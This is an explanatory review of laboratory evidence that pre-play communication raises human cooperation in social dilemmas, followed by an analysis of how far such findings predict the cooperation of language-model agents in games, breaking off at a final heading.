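# What human experiments on communication in social dilemmas predict for AI agents

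## Social dilemmas and cheap talk

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Neighbours around a lake face one when each wants to fertilise their garden but all want clean water. Economists and psychologists have studied such situations in the laboratory since 1950, and have repeatedly found that people who can talk before they choose cooperate far more than people who can't. According to standard game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this talk should make no difference because it doesn't bind anyone.

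Language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a large language model to choose actions, can now play these games too. Researchers can put several agents in a social dilemma, let them exchange messages and record their moves. Whether the human findings are any guide to how these agents will behave depends on why talk works among people. The reasons are hard to discuss without first seeing why, in theory, talk shouldn't work.

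### The prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player social dilemma in which each player does better by defecting (not cooperating), whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin (1996) present it in *Cheap Talk* as a joint enterprise in which Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8.

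Susan does better by slacking whatever Roberto does. If he works hard, she gets 8 by slacking and 7 by working. If he slacks, she gets 6 by slacking and 5 by working. In game theory terms, low effort strictly dominates high effort. The same is true for Roberto, so both slack and get 6, although each would get 7 if both worked hard. Mutual slacking is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player gains by deviating alone.

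The public-goods game is the version for groups. Each player keeps tokens or puts them in a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, used numbers that are common in the literature: groups of four, 10 tokens each, and a payment to every member of 0.4 times whatever the pool contains. That 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, what a contributor gets back personally from one token put in the pool. A player's earnings in a round are therefore

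(10 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If each player either contributes everything or keeps everything, the possible results are these:

| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Each token in the pool produces 1.6 for the group but returns only 0.4 to its owner, who would have earned 1 by keeping it. Contributing therefore costs a player 0.6 per token, or 6 for all ten, whatever the others do. If the other three players contribute everything, a player earns 16 by doing the same and 22 by keeping everything. If they keep everything, those earnings fall to 4 and 10. Keeping everything is the dominant choice, but when all four players do it, they earn 10 each instead of the 16 they would have earned by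 contributing everything.

*Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* (Cox and Stoddard, 2018) states that the dilemma exists only when the marginal per capita return is between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of players. For a group of four, the lower limit is 0.25. Below it, the pool returns less than the players put in. Above 1, each player gets back more than they contribute, so they have no temptation to withhold money.

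### One round or many

All of this concerns a one-shot game, which the players play only once. In a repeated game, a player can respond to defection by defecting in later rounds. If nobody knows which round will be the last, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. For instance, both players might cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. Many other patterns of play can also be equilibria, so the players still have to settle on one.

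In theory, repetition can't sustain cooperation if players know which round is last. Bochet and colleagues, for example, used ten rounds. In round ten, there is no future cooperation to protect, so everyone keeps their tokens. In round nine, players know this will happen whatever they do, so they keep their tokens too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so no one contributes even in round one.

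People don't always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of the study, pointed out that this left open what would be rational in a single round.

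The unravelling argument also needs strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the others are rational, and must stay certain even after a long run of cooperation that rational players should never have produced. If players are even slightly unsure, the conclusion changes. Bochet and colleagues favour an explanation in which players see a small chance that a partner will genuinely reciprocate cooperation. Even a selfish player can then benefit from cooperating in the early rounds to build a reputation. This makes the effect of talk hard to isolate in repeated games, because reputation may also affect cooperation. A one-shot game with strangers is a cleaner test because players have no later rounds in which to benefit from a reputation.

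### Why talk should change nothing

Cheap talk means costless messages that bind nobody and do not change the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin point out that it can still be informative. In their example, a firm wants to put Sally in a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she isn't, and Sally wants the job that suits her. She tells the firm how able she is, and the firm believes her because lying would only get her the wrong job.

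In a one-shot social dilemma, by contrast, talk cannot change a player's best choice. Suppose the four players in the public-goods game talk for five minutes and all announce that they will contribute 10 tokens. This doesn't change the payoffs. If Ann, one of the four, believes the other three completely, she expects them to contribute 30 tokens in total, so she would earn 16 by contributing and 22 by keeping her tokens. If she believes none of them, she expects them to contribute nothing, so she would earn 4 by contributing and 10 by keeping her tokens. The conversation can change how much she expects the others to contribute, but whatever she expects, she earns 6 more by keeping her tokens.

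The others can work this out about Ann too, so they learn nothing from her announcement. She wants them to contribute whether or not she plans to, so she has the same reason to say "10" either way. Adding rounds doesn't help if the players know which round is last. Messages can't affect contributions in the final round, so a reputation for honesty is worth nothing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, for messages as well as contributions.

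Cox and Stoddard spell out that last argument for a variant in which the marginal per capita return is uncertain and three players each hold a private hint about it. In theory, everyone should report good news and contribute nothing. In their experiment, participants mostly told the truth, even in a round that everyone knew was the last, but they lied more when Cox and Stoddard raised the gain from lying.

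### The stag hunt and two tests of a message

Talk is more likely to help in a related game, the stag hunt. Cooperating in this game is best if the others cooperate and worst if they don't, so the problem is trust rather than temptation to defect. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. The table shows Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for this game beside those for Susan and Roberto.

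| Your payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 7 | 9 |
| you defect, the other cooperates | 8 | 8 |
| both defect | 6 | 7 |
| you cooperate, the other defects | 5 | 0 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria. Either both players hunt stag or both hunt rabbits, and both players prefer the first. But a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If Calliope hunts stag with probability p, Artemis's expected payoff is 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits, so hunting stag is better only when p is above 7/8. Unless she has some reason to be confident that Calliope will hunt stag, a cautious Artemis will hunt rabbits.

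Artemis could try to supply the reason by saying "I will hunt stag," but Calliope can always ignore her. Any game has an equilibrium in which the listener treats all messages as noise and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language. They argue that real listeners start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They turn that question into two tests.

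A message is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together, her message to him, "I'm off to Eatery 2", is both. If she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there and so wants to go. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe the message, because she would then eat alone.

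In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. It is not self-committing because, if Roberto believes Susan and works hard, her best reply is still to slack, which gets her 8 instead of 7. It is not self-signalling because she wants him to believe it even when she intends to slack. The same is true in the public-goods game, for the same reasons.

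In the stag hunt, Artemis's message that she will hunt the stag is self-committing. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt the stag, and joining her gives Artemis 9, compared with 8 for hunting rabbits. This does not establish that Artemis would want Calliope to believe the message only if it were true.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that Artemis would want Calliope to believe her whatever she plans to hunt herself. Suppose Artemis has decided on rabbits. She gets 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too and 8 if Calliope hunts stag and leaves her the rabbits, so she wants Calliope to believe "I will hunt stag" even though it is false. Artemis will say this whether or not she means it, so Calliope learns nothing from hearing it, and an agreement to hunt stag is no evidence that anyone will.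 Lo (2007) summarizes the disagreement in *Language and Coordination Games*. For Farrell, a self-committing statement is enough to secure coordination, while Aumann requires it to be self-signalling as well.

Farrell and Rabin concede that the argument has force but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal anyway. The payoffs give them some support. If Calliope believes Artemis's message, Artemis gets 8 by lying and 9 by being honest, so lying is attractive only if she has already settled on rabbits. Farrell made this point about timing in 1988, arguing that Aumann's criticism is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they speak first.

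Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both claims with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked a paper form to show which move they intended to make, the other player read it, and then both chose. After a cooperative message, both players cooperated in 282 of 315 cases (89.5%), compared with 16% of pairs without messages. The order of writing and choosing made a large difference. When senders had to fix their move before writing the message, the rate was 38%, and it varied widely between groups. In one group of six, cooperation followed every cooperative message, while another group cooperated in only 3 of 46 choices.

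Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had found more support for Aumann. In their stag hunt, both players sent messages, and 81% of the messages announced cooperation, but players cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Charness reran the game with the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, and 84% of pairs reached the good outcome, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. Aumann's objection describes a real weakness in such agreements, but talk can still help. Schlag and Vida (2015) have since built a theory of credible communication that treats talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions.

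Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same paper forms, and the results largely fit the standard theory. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but after such an announcement only about one in ten senders and one in ten receivers cooperated. But in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) had pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with some players choosing before they met and others after two minutes of unrestricted conversation. The cooperation rate was 21% among those who chose before meeting and 77% among those who talked first.

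Farrell and Rabin suggest in a footnote where the theory may go wrong. When stakes are moderate, they write, people seem to treat the prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if and only if the other player does. Suppose Susan dislikes letting down a hard-working Roberto enough to lower her payoff from slacking while he works by 1.5, from 8 to 6.5. She gets 7 by working alongside him, so her prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. "I will put in high effort" is then self-committing. It is still not self-signalling, and a Susan who didn't mind letting him down would say the same thing. Yet something in two minutes of conversation made cooperation more than three times as common.

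## How much talking raises cooperation among people

Other experiments have produced effects nearly as large as the rise from 21% to 77% that He, Offerman and van de Ven observed. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that covers more than a hundred experimental conditions from experiments between 1958 and 1992. Sally used regression to control for other features, such as group size and the gain from defecting, and found that discussion raised the cooperation rate by roughly 40 percentage points.

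### Two estimates of the average effect

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of d = 1.01. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically differ from their group's average. This makes results comparable across experiments with different games and scales. Suppose players who can't talk contribute 4 of their 10 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A d of 1.01 then means that players who can talk contribute about 7 on average.

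If contributions follow a bell curve, a d of 1.01 means that the average player who talked contributes more than 84% of the players who didn't. Many experiments offer only two choices, cooperate or defect. For these, a standard conversion shows that the same d multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 6. If 30% of people cooperate without talking, about 73% would cooperate after talking.

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a newer and much larger meta-analysis, gives a smaller estimate for communication, d = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59). It covers six decades of research on prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. One analysis compared 2,340 cooperation rates, from 229,528 participants, across studies. The estimate above comes from a second analysis, limited to studies that varied communication themselves. This is a cleaner test because the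 groups being compared come from the same study.

| | Balliet | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 45 | 191, from 76 studies |
| Average d | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| Average talker cooperates more than | 84% of silent players | 68% of silent players |
| A silent cooperation rate of 30% becomes | about 73% | about 50% |

Part of the gap may come from the medium. Balliet found a much weaker effect for written messages than for face-to-face talk, and newer experiments often have people type to each other. The two projects also selected their studies differently. A prediction for a new experiment should probably start closer to the lower figure, unless the participants will meet in person.

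Even the lower figure is large for something that doesn't change the payoffs. *Institutions and Cooperation* reports d = 0.60 for letting players punish each other and d = 0.46 for letting them reward each other, so talk did about as well as rewards. Standard theory can easily explain why punishments and rewards might work, because they change what a player earns.

### Where talk helps most

Jin and colleagues also tested whether talk helps more when players' interests conflict more sharply. They measured the conflict with the K index:

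K = (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

K is near 1 when interests hardly conflict and near 0 when they conflict severely. In Susan and Roberto's prisoner's dilemma, K is (7 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 1/3. The public-goods game with four players and a marginal per capita return of 0.4 has different payoffs but the same K, since (16 − 10)/(22 − 4) is also 1/3.

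Talk helped more when K was lower. In the main regression across studies, communication multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.9 when K was 1/3 and by about 1.4 when K was 0.8. Comparisons within studies point in the same direction. This pattern is less certain than the average effect. When Jin and colleagues kept only games between real participants, leaving out computer opponents and imaginary partners, talk still appeared to help more at lower K, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. When they measured conflict by the marginal per capita return instead of K, they found no reliable pattern.

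Talk seems to help more where the temptation to defect is strong than in games like the stag hunt. This fits poorly with the standard theory, in which talk works only by helping people coordinate and so should help most in games like the stag hunt. A more mundane explanation is that people already cooperate a good deal in easy games, which leaves less room for talk to help, although measuring the effect in odds partly allows for this.

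Group size may work similarly. Balliet found that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups, which tend to cooperate less to begin with. Jin and colleagues found an effect of group size on cooperation of d = −0.35 in the studies that varied it.

In the regressions in *Institutions and Cooperation*, two-way communication was associated with clearly more cooperation than one-way communication, and one-way communication was statistically indistinguishable from none. This fits Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where one-way messages did little, but not the stag hunt experiments, where messages from one player worked better than messages from both.

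### What people have to talk about

In *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior*, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) tried to find out which part of a conversation matters, something an average can't show. They put people in groups of eight to play a single round for real money, and gave different groups different things to discuss. Each person who cooperated added $1.50 to the payoff of each of the other seven, but earned $8.00 less than they would have by defecting.

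If all eight cooperated, each therefore earned $2.50 (seven times $1.50, minus $8.00). If all eight defected, they earned nothing. A lone defector earned $10.50, and a lone cooperator lost $8.00. The K index of this game is about 0.14, so the conflict was much sharper than in the games described so far.

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, explains the reasoning behind the design. A face-to-face conversation about a dilemma lets people get to know each other as human beings, lets them discuss the problem and lets them make commitments. Dawes and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time:

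| Before choosing, the group | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| did not communicate | 30% |
| talked for ten minutes about an irrelevant topic | 32% |
| discussed the dilemma, but could not ask for commitments | 72% |
| discussed the dilemma, then each member publicly declared a choice | 71% |

Some groups discussed an irrelevant topic, the proportion of people at various income levels in Eugene, Oregon. They spent about as much time together as the other groups, but the discussion raised cooperation by only two percentage points. Discussing the dilemma raised it by about forty points, which is close to Sally's average. Converted into d, the effect is also close to Balliet's average.

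The declarations didn't raise cooperation beyond the level reached with discussion alone. This doesn't show that promises are useless, because the experimenters required everyone to declare and everyone promised to cooperate. Dawes remarks that promising to cooperate was the only reasonable thing to say whatever a person intended, as it was for Ann in the public-goods game.

The groups played only once, so reputation within the game can't explain the cooperation. Reputation outside the laboratory is harder to rule out, since the players had sat face to face and might meet again, but in the main experiment they did not have to reveal their choices to one another. When Dawes and colleagues made choices public in a pilot session, the cooperators were so hostile that the three defectors stayed behind until the others had presumably gone. Even in the main experiment, some participants grew tearful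 or asked to leave by the back door to avoid seeing the people who had double-crossed them, so they plainly cared about more than their payoffs.

Later experiments on irrelevant talk had mixed results. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024) review several in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*. Bouas and Komorita (1996) also found no benefit from discussing an unrelated topic, but Kurzban (2001) found that unrelated messages sent by computer did raise cooperation.

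Hoenow and Pourviseh suspected that the design of the earlier studies had affected their results. Participants knew about the coming game but had to avoid mentioning it, which may have strained the conversation. In Hoenow and Pourviseh's experiment, with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, some groups discussed an unrelated topic before they had heard of the public-goods game. These groups cooperated more than groups that hadn't talked, but less than groups that could discuss the dilemma. Irrelevant talk may therefore raise cooperation when it comes naturally, but in both experiments people cooperated most when they could talk about the choice they faced.

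### When the game goes on

In *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior*, Isaac and Walker (1988) added or removed communication partway through a repeated public-goods game. Some groups of four could talk before each of the first ten rounds and then played ten more in silence, while others started in silence and could talk later. Without communication, contributions in this kind of game drift towards zero over the rounds. Communication brought groups significantly closer to the best joint result.

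Isaac and Walker let some groups talk and then stopped the conversations, to test whether cooperation depends on continued talk. These groups kept some of the benefit, although their contributions tended to fall. Isaac and Walker also tried more complicated versions, including some in which members had unequal numbers of tokens, to test whether the effect depended on everyone being in the same position.

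Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied how talking affects cooperation over a shared resource in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Such a resource, like a fishery or a pasture, becomes less productive as people use it more. In their game, eight players divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and the resource. If the group put in X tokens, the resource produced 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players shared in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

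After subtracting the 5 cents each token could have earned elsewhere, the group's net gain from investing X tokens in the resource is 18X − 0.25X² cents. This gain peaks at 324 cents, when the players invest 36 tokens in total. But at that point each player can earn more by adding tokens, because the others bear most of the resulting loss. If all eight players consider only their own earnings, they invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the group's gain falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

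Players who had plenty of tokens but could not communicate did even worse, getting only about a fifth of the possible gain. Groups got a little over half after a single discussion, and nearly three-quarters when they could talk before every round. Players could see the group's total but not who had broken an agreement, so groups with repeated discussions could still complain about overuse and renew their agreement. A group with only one discussion had no way to repair its agreement once players began to break it.

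Ostrom, Walker and Gardner also let some players pay a fee to fine another player. Without talk, fines improved the use of the resource somewhat, but after paying the fees and fines, players ended up with less than silent groups that had no fines. Groups that had both a discussion and fines kept about two-thirds of the possible gain after fees and fines. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines kept about 90%, largely because they seldom had to use them.

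The main thesis of this research, as Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014) summarise it in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, is that non-binding talk may be enough for people to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator. The gap between one discussion and many suggests that they need to talk repeatedly, at least when the temptation to overuse the resource is strong. This doesn't contradict Balliet, who found no reliable difference between communication before a repeated game and during it. Balliet's result is an average over many kinds of games, which could easily hide a difference in a demanding one.

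### How well the finding holds up

Many of these experiments used students, who may be unusually cooperative or unusually selfish. Jin and colleagues found no difference in average cooperation between student and non-student samples, but that comparison doesn't show whether talk affects both groups equally. The Namibian experiment is more direct evidence on that question, and face-to-face discussion strongly increased cooperation there too.

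In the same experiment, both kinds of conversation worked mainly when group members were not already socially close. Friends and relatives seem to have had less to gain from talking because their ties already encouraged some cooperation. The comparison across studies by Jin and colleagues excluded games between people who knew each other, so its estimate may overstate how much a conversation would raise cooperation in a close-knit group.

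Small samples are a harder problem to fix, particularly in the older work. Eight people who talk together make eight choices after only one conversation. If one persuasive member wins over the other seven, their choices are closer to one observation than to eight. A percentage based on a few dozen choices can therefore be much less precise than it looks.

Low stakes are only a limited concern. In the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, defecting paid $8.00 more than cooperating, a substantial sum for a few minutes in 1977, yet most people who had discussed the dilemma cooperated. In Bonacich (1976), which Dawes reviews, a lone defector in a group of five could earn up to $9.00. The groups could talk, and 94% of choices were cooperative, but there was no silent group for comparison.

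Trivial stakes may hide the effect of talking on cooperation. Caldwell (1976) asked participants to act as if each point were worth a dollar. Talk alone raised cooperation, but not by a statistically significant amount. Caldwell suggested that people might have treated the game less as a competition if the money had been real. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if a player could gain a year's salary by defecting.

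The experimenter's influence is harder to rule out. By setting aside ten minutes for a group to discuss a dilemma, an experimenter may be hinting that a good participant would cooperate. Comparing these groups with groups told to discuss something else doesn't solve the problem, because only the first instruction draws attention to the dilemma. An accident in an early experiment helps a little. Rapoport and colleagues (1962) wanted to study play without communication, but their participants talked during a break between two long sessions. Dawes recounts that cooperation was high afterwards, and that the experimenters set those results aside because the conversations had spoiled the design. Nobody had invited the participants to talk, so an invitation can't explain their cooperation, although hours of practice might.

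Publication bias could inflate the average if researchers publish only the experiments in which talking raises cooperation. Published work supplied 94% of the cooperation rates that Jin and colleagues compared across studies. When such bias exists, small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Jin and colleagues ran two tests for this pattern and found no significant sign of it for communication. The same tests did find a problem in the studies of conflicting interests, so they can detect one. They can still miss bias that affects large and small studies alike.

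The most important qualification is that the effect varies widely between experiments. The confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.59 is for the average effect. *Institutions and Cooperation* gives a 95% prediction interval of −0.69 to 1.62 for the effect in a single new setting. If effects follow a bell curve, talking would have no effect or reduce cooperation in roughly one new setting in five.

Hoenow and Pourviseh cite two field studies in which communication didn't increase cooperation. In one of them, Ghate and colleagues (2013) argued that the villagers trusted each other enough to cooperate without communicating.

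*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports that communication can fail to raise cooperation even where standard theory allows it to help. Strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication brought no improvement, others made efficient play less common, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit themselves to an action.

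## When a finding about people can predict a language model

Talk raises cooperation among people in most settings, although not in all. Concluding that it will do the same for language-model agents takes three further premises:

- Talk works among people through a particular mechanism, such as a reluctance to break promises.
- The agents have what this mechanism needs. In the case of promises, announcing a contribution must make an agent more likely to contribute.
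- The mechanism can operate in the game at hand. The agents have to understand the payoffs, for example, and can't already be cooperating all the time.

Experiments with people can identify the mechanism behind a finding, but they can't show whether a language-model agent has the same mechanism. Transfer, which means applying a finding about people to language-model agents, therefore needs further support. This could come from the structure of the game, models' imitation of people, or the models' later training.

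### Structure, imitation and training

The structure of a game is the same for anyone who plays it. Two computer programs in the stag hunt would need to be as sure of each other's cooperation as Artemis and Calliope would. Information that makes a player sure enough therefore helps the two cooperate, provided that the player cares about the payoffs and acts on them. But it can't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

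Language models can imitate people because they first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. That text describes many people who make promises, keep them and resent those who don't. A model may reproduce these patterns whether or not it has anything like the human motive. The text also includes game theory textbooks, in which rational players defect, so a model's behaviour may depend on whether the prompt reads like a negotiation or an exam question.

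Developers then train models further, for instance to be honest and helpful, or to earn reward by completing tasks. This training could make an agent keep its word more reliably than people do, or it could remove a human habit that reduces its reward. Human experiments are little help in predicting which will happen, because that depends on what the developer rewarded and how far the trained behavior extends beyond the situations used in training.

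The three routes lead to different predictions for each explanation of why talk works:

| | Structure | Imitation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Matter only if breaking one has a later cost | Agents keep them about as often as people do | Honesty training makes agents keep them even in secret; training to win may do the opposite |
| Group identity | A shared label changes nothing unless it changes the payoffs | Labels raise cooperation within the group, as among people | Agents trained to treat everyone fairly ignore labels |
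| Coordination | Talk helps when all players gain from following the same plan | Agents choose plans that people find obvious, such as equal shares | Agreeable agents accept the first reasonable proposal |
| Type recognition | Words help only if a free rider can't easily say the same thing | Agents trust the verbal cues that people trust | Agents with similar training all sound cooperative, so words reveal less |

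The routes' predictions differ most clearly for a promise made in a one-shot dilemma when nobody could discover that it was broken. Models can also be in situations that no human experiment covers. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits given to a "fork" of itself as highly as credits given to itself.

### How models play without talking

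Games without messages are a useful first test because they show whether models respond to payoffs and partners at all. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games with one another and with simple scripted partners. GPT-4 did well in prisoner's dilemmas, largely by defecting. When a scripted partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. But when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round three.

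GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People commonly solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to match the choices of a scripted partner that alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Later models play very differently from GPT-4 and from each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models scored similarly in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso gives a human average of about 37% for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

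The models at the two extremes faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as scripted strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only scripted strategies, each once per game. But the gap was already there in the first round, before any opponent had acted, when Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time and GPT-5 Nano less than 3%.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Like GPT-4, it is quick to retaliate, but it behaves like a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates if sufficiently confident that the others will. Reassurance could therefore affect it in principle. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected whatever its partner had done, so reassurance is unlikely to change its behavior.

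The models differ again in the last round. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which makes sense for a player that cooperates only to protect its reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, so reputation can't be the only reason it cooperates.

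Affonso attributes the models' shared strategic skill to the text they all learn from, and their differences in cooperation to each company's later training. Anthropic's four most capable models in the sample cooperated at nearly identical rates, between 69% and 71.5%, which supports the explanation based on later training. But OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and companies differ in more than their training methods, so the results don't establish it.

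For a time, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed worse at cooperating. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a public-goods game for seven players. Each round, players could choose to join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. The researchers gave the models no goal and did not let them exchange messages. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 contributed by people in the original experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, often explaining that keeping its tokens maximised its own payoff.

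Even Llama's resemblance to people was partly superficial, because every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often. The evidence against reasoning was also weaker than it looked, since two of the five reasoning set-ups ran only once.

Newer evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 models in six games. On a scale from 0 (the group's best outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), the reasoning versions scored 0.02 higher than the others (interval −0.07 to 0.11). Reasoning may also help models understand the game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), older models without reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time in a game where cooperating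 gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did. A model that often fails to cooperate in such a game probably hasn't understood the payoffs, so its cooperation in a real dilemma is hard to interpret.

### Comparing models with people

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games. Models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people. In a social dilemma, being closer to equilibrium means cooperating less, so the review gives no single correction for predicting a model's behavior from a human result.

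Models that match people often do so only at the start of a game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had small open-weight models play a four-player public-goods game with a marginal per capita return of 0.4. People typically begin by contributing about half their tokens and end near 15%. Eight of the eleven models with complete data began within ten percentage points of the human level, but none ended that close. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first.

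Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Researchers usually attribute the decline among people to conditional cooperators who give less after others let them down. In Bin Tareaf's game, the contributions of a simple program that follows this rule fell from 48% to 7% of its tokens.

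When given a figure for the others' average contribution, Teo's largest model adjusted its own about as strongly as human conditional cooperators do, but its contributions didn't decline over an actual game. It contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but mostly didn't cut its contribution in a round that Teo had explicitly marked as the last. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the general kind of game instead of working one out as they play.

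The same experiment provides some of the better evidence for the training route, because it compares models of the same family and size. Versions that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions contributed more in the first round than versions without this tuning. The models are old and small by 2026 standards, so the size of the difference may not be the same in newer ones.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer commercial models respond to what is at stake. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they haven't paid in. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p. Sharing the cost equally leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody pays, each is left with 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only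 when p is above 1/2.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every risk level above zero, even at 10%. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9 units even at zero risk, when paying benefited nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that paid nothing at zero risk.

When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which strategy paid more, three of the models mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly did, so a failure to identify the better strategy doesn't fully explain the payments. Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that an equal split may be the obvious number to choose, or that later training may have taught the models to pay their share unless told otherwise. Either way, the models' payments followed neither the payoffs nor the human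 pattern.

A group of agents can also match the human average even when the individual agents don't behave like people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tested nine models and continued with the one closest to the human average, which made a match more likely. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%. But individual cooperation rates varied far more among people (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points) than among agents (7 points).

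The agents also reacted differently from people. Among players who had just defected on the grid, neighbours' cooperation had opposite effects on agents and people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that, over a hundred rounds, people cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, as expected if they were building a relationship, while the models cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner.

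These reactions matter more than the averages for predicting how communication affects cooperation. A reassuring message may change the choice of an agent that is waiting to see whether others will cooperate. It will not change the choice of an agent that contributes an equal share regardless, even if the two cooperate equally often without communicating.

### How an experiment can mislead

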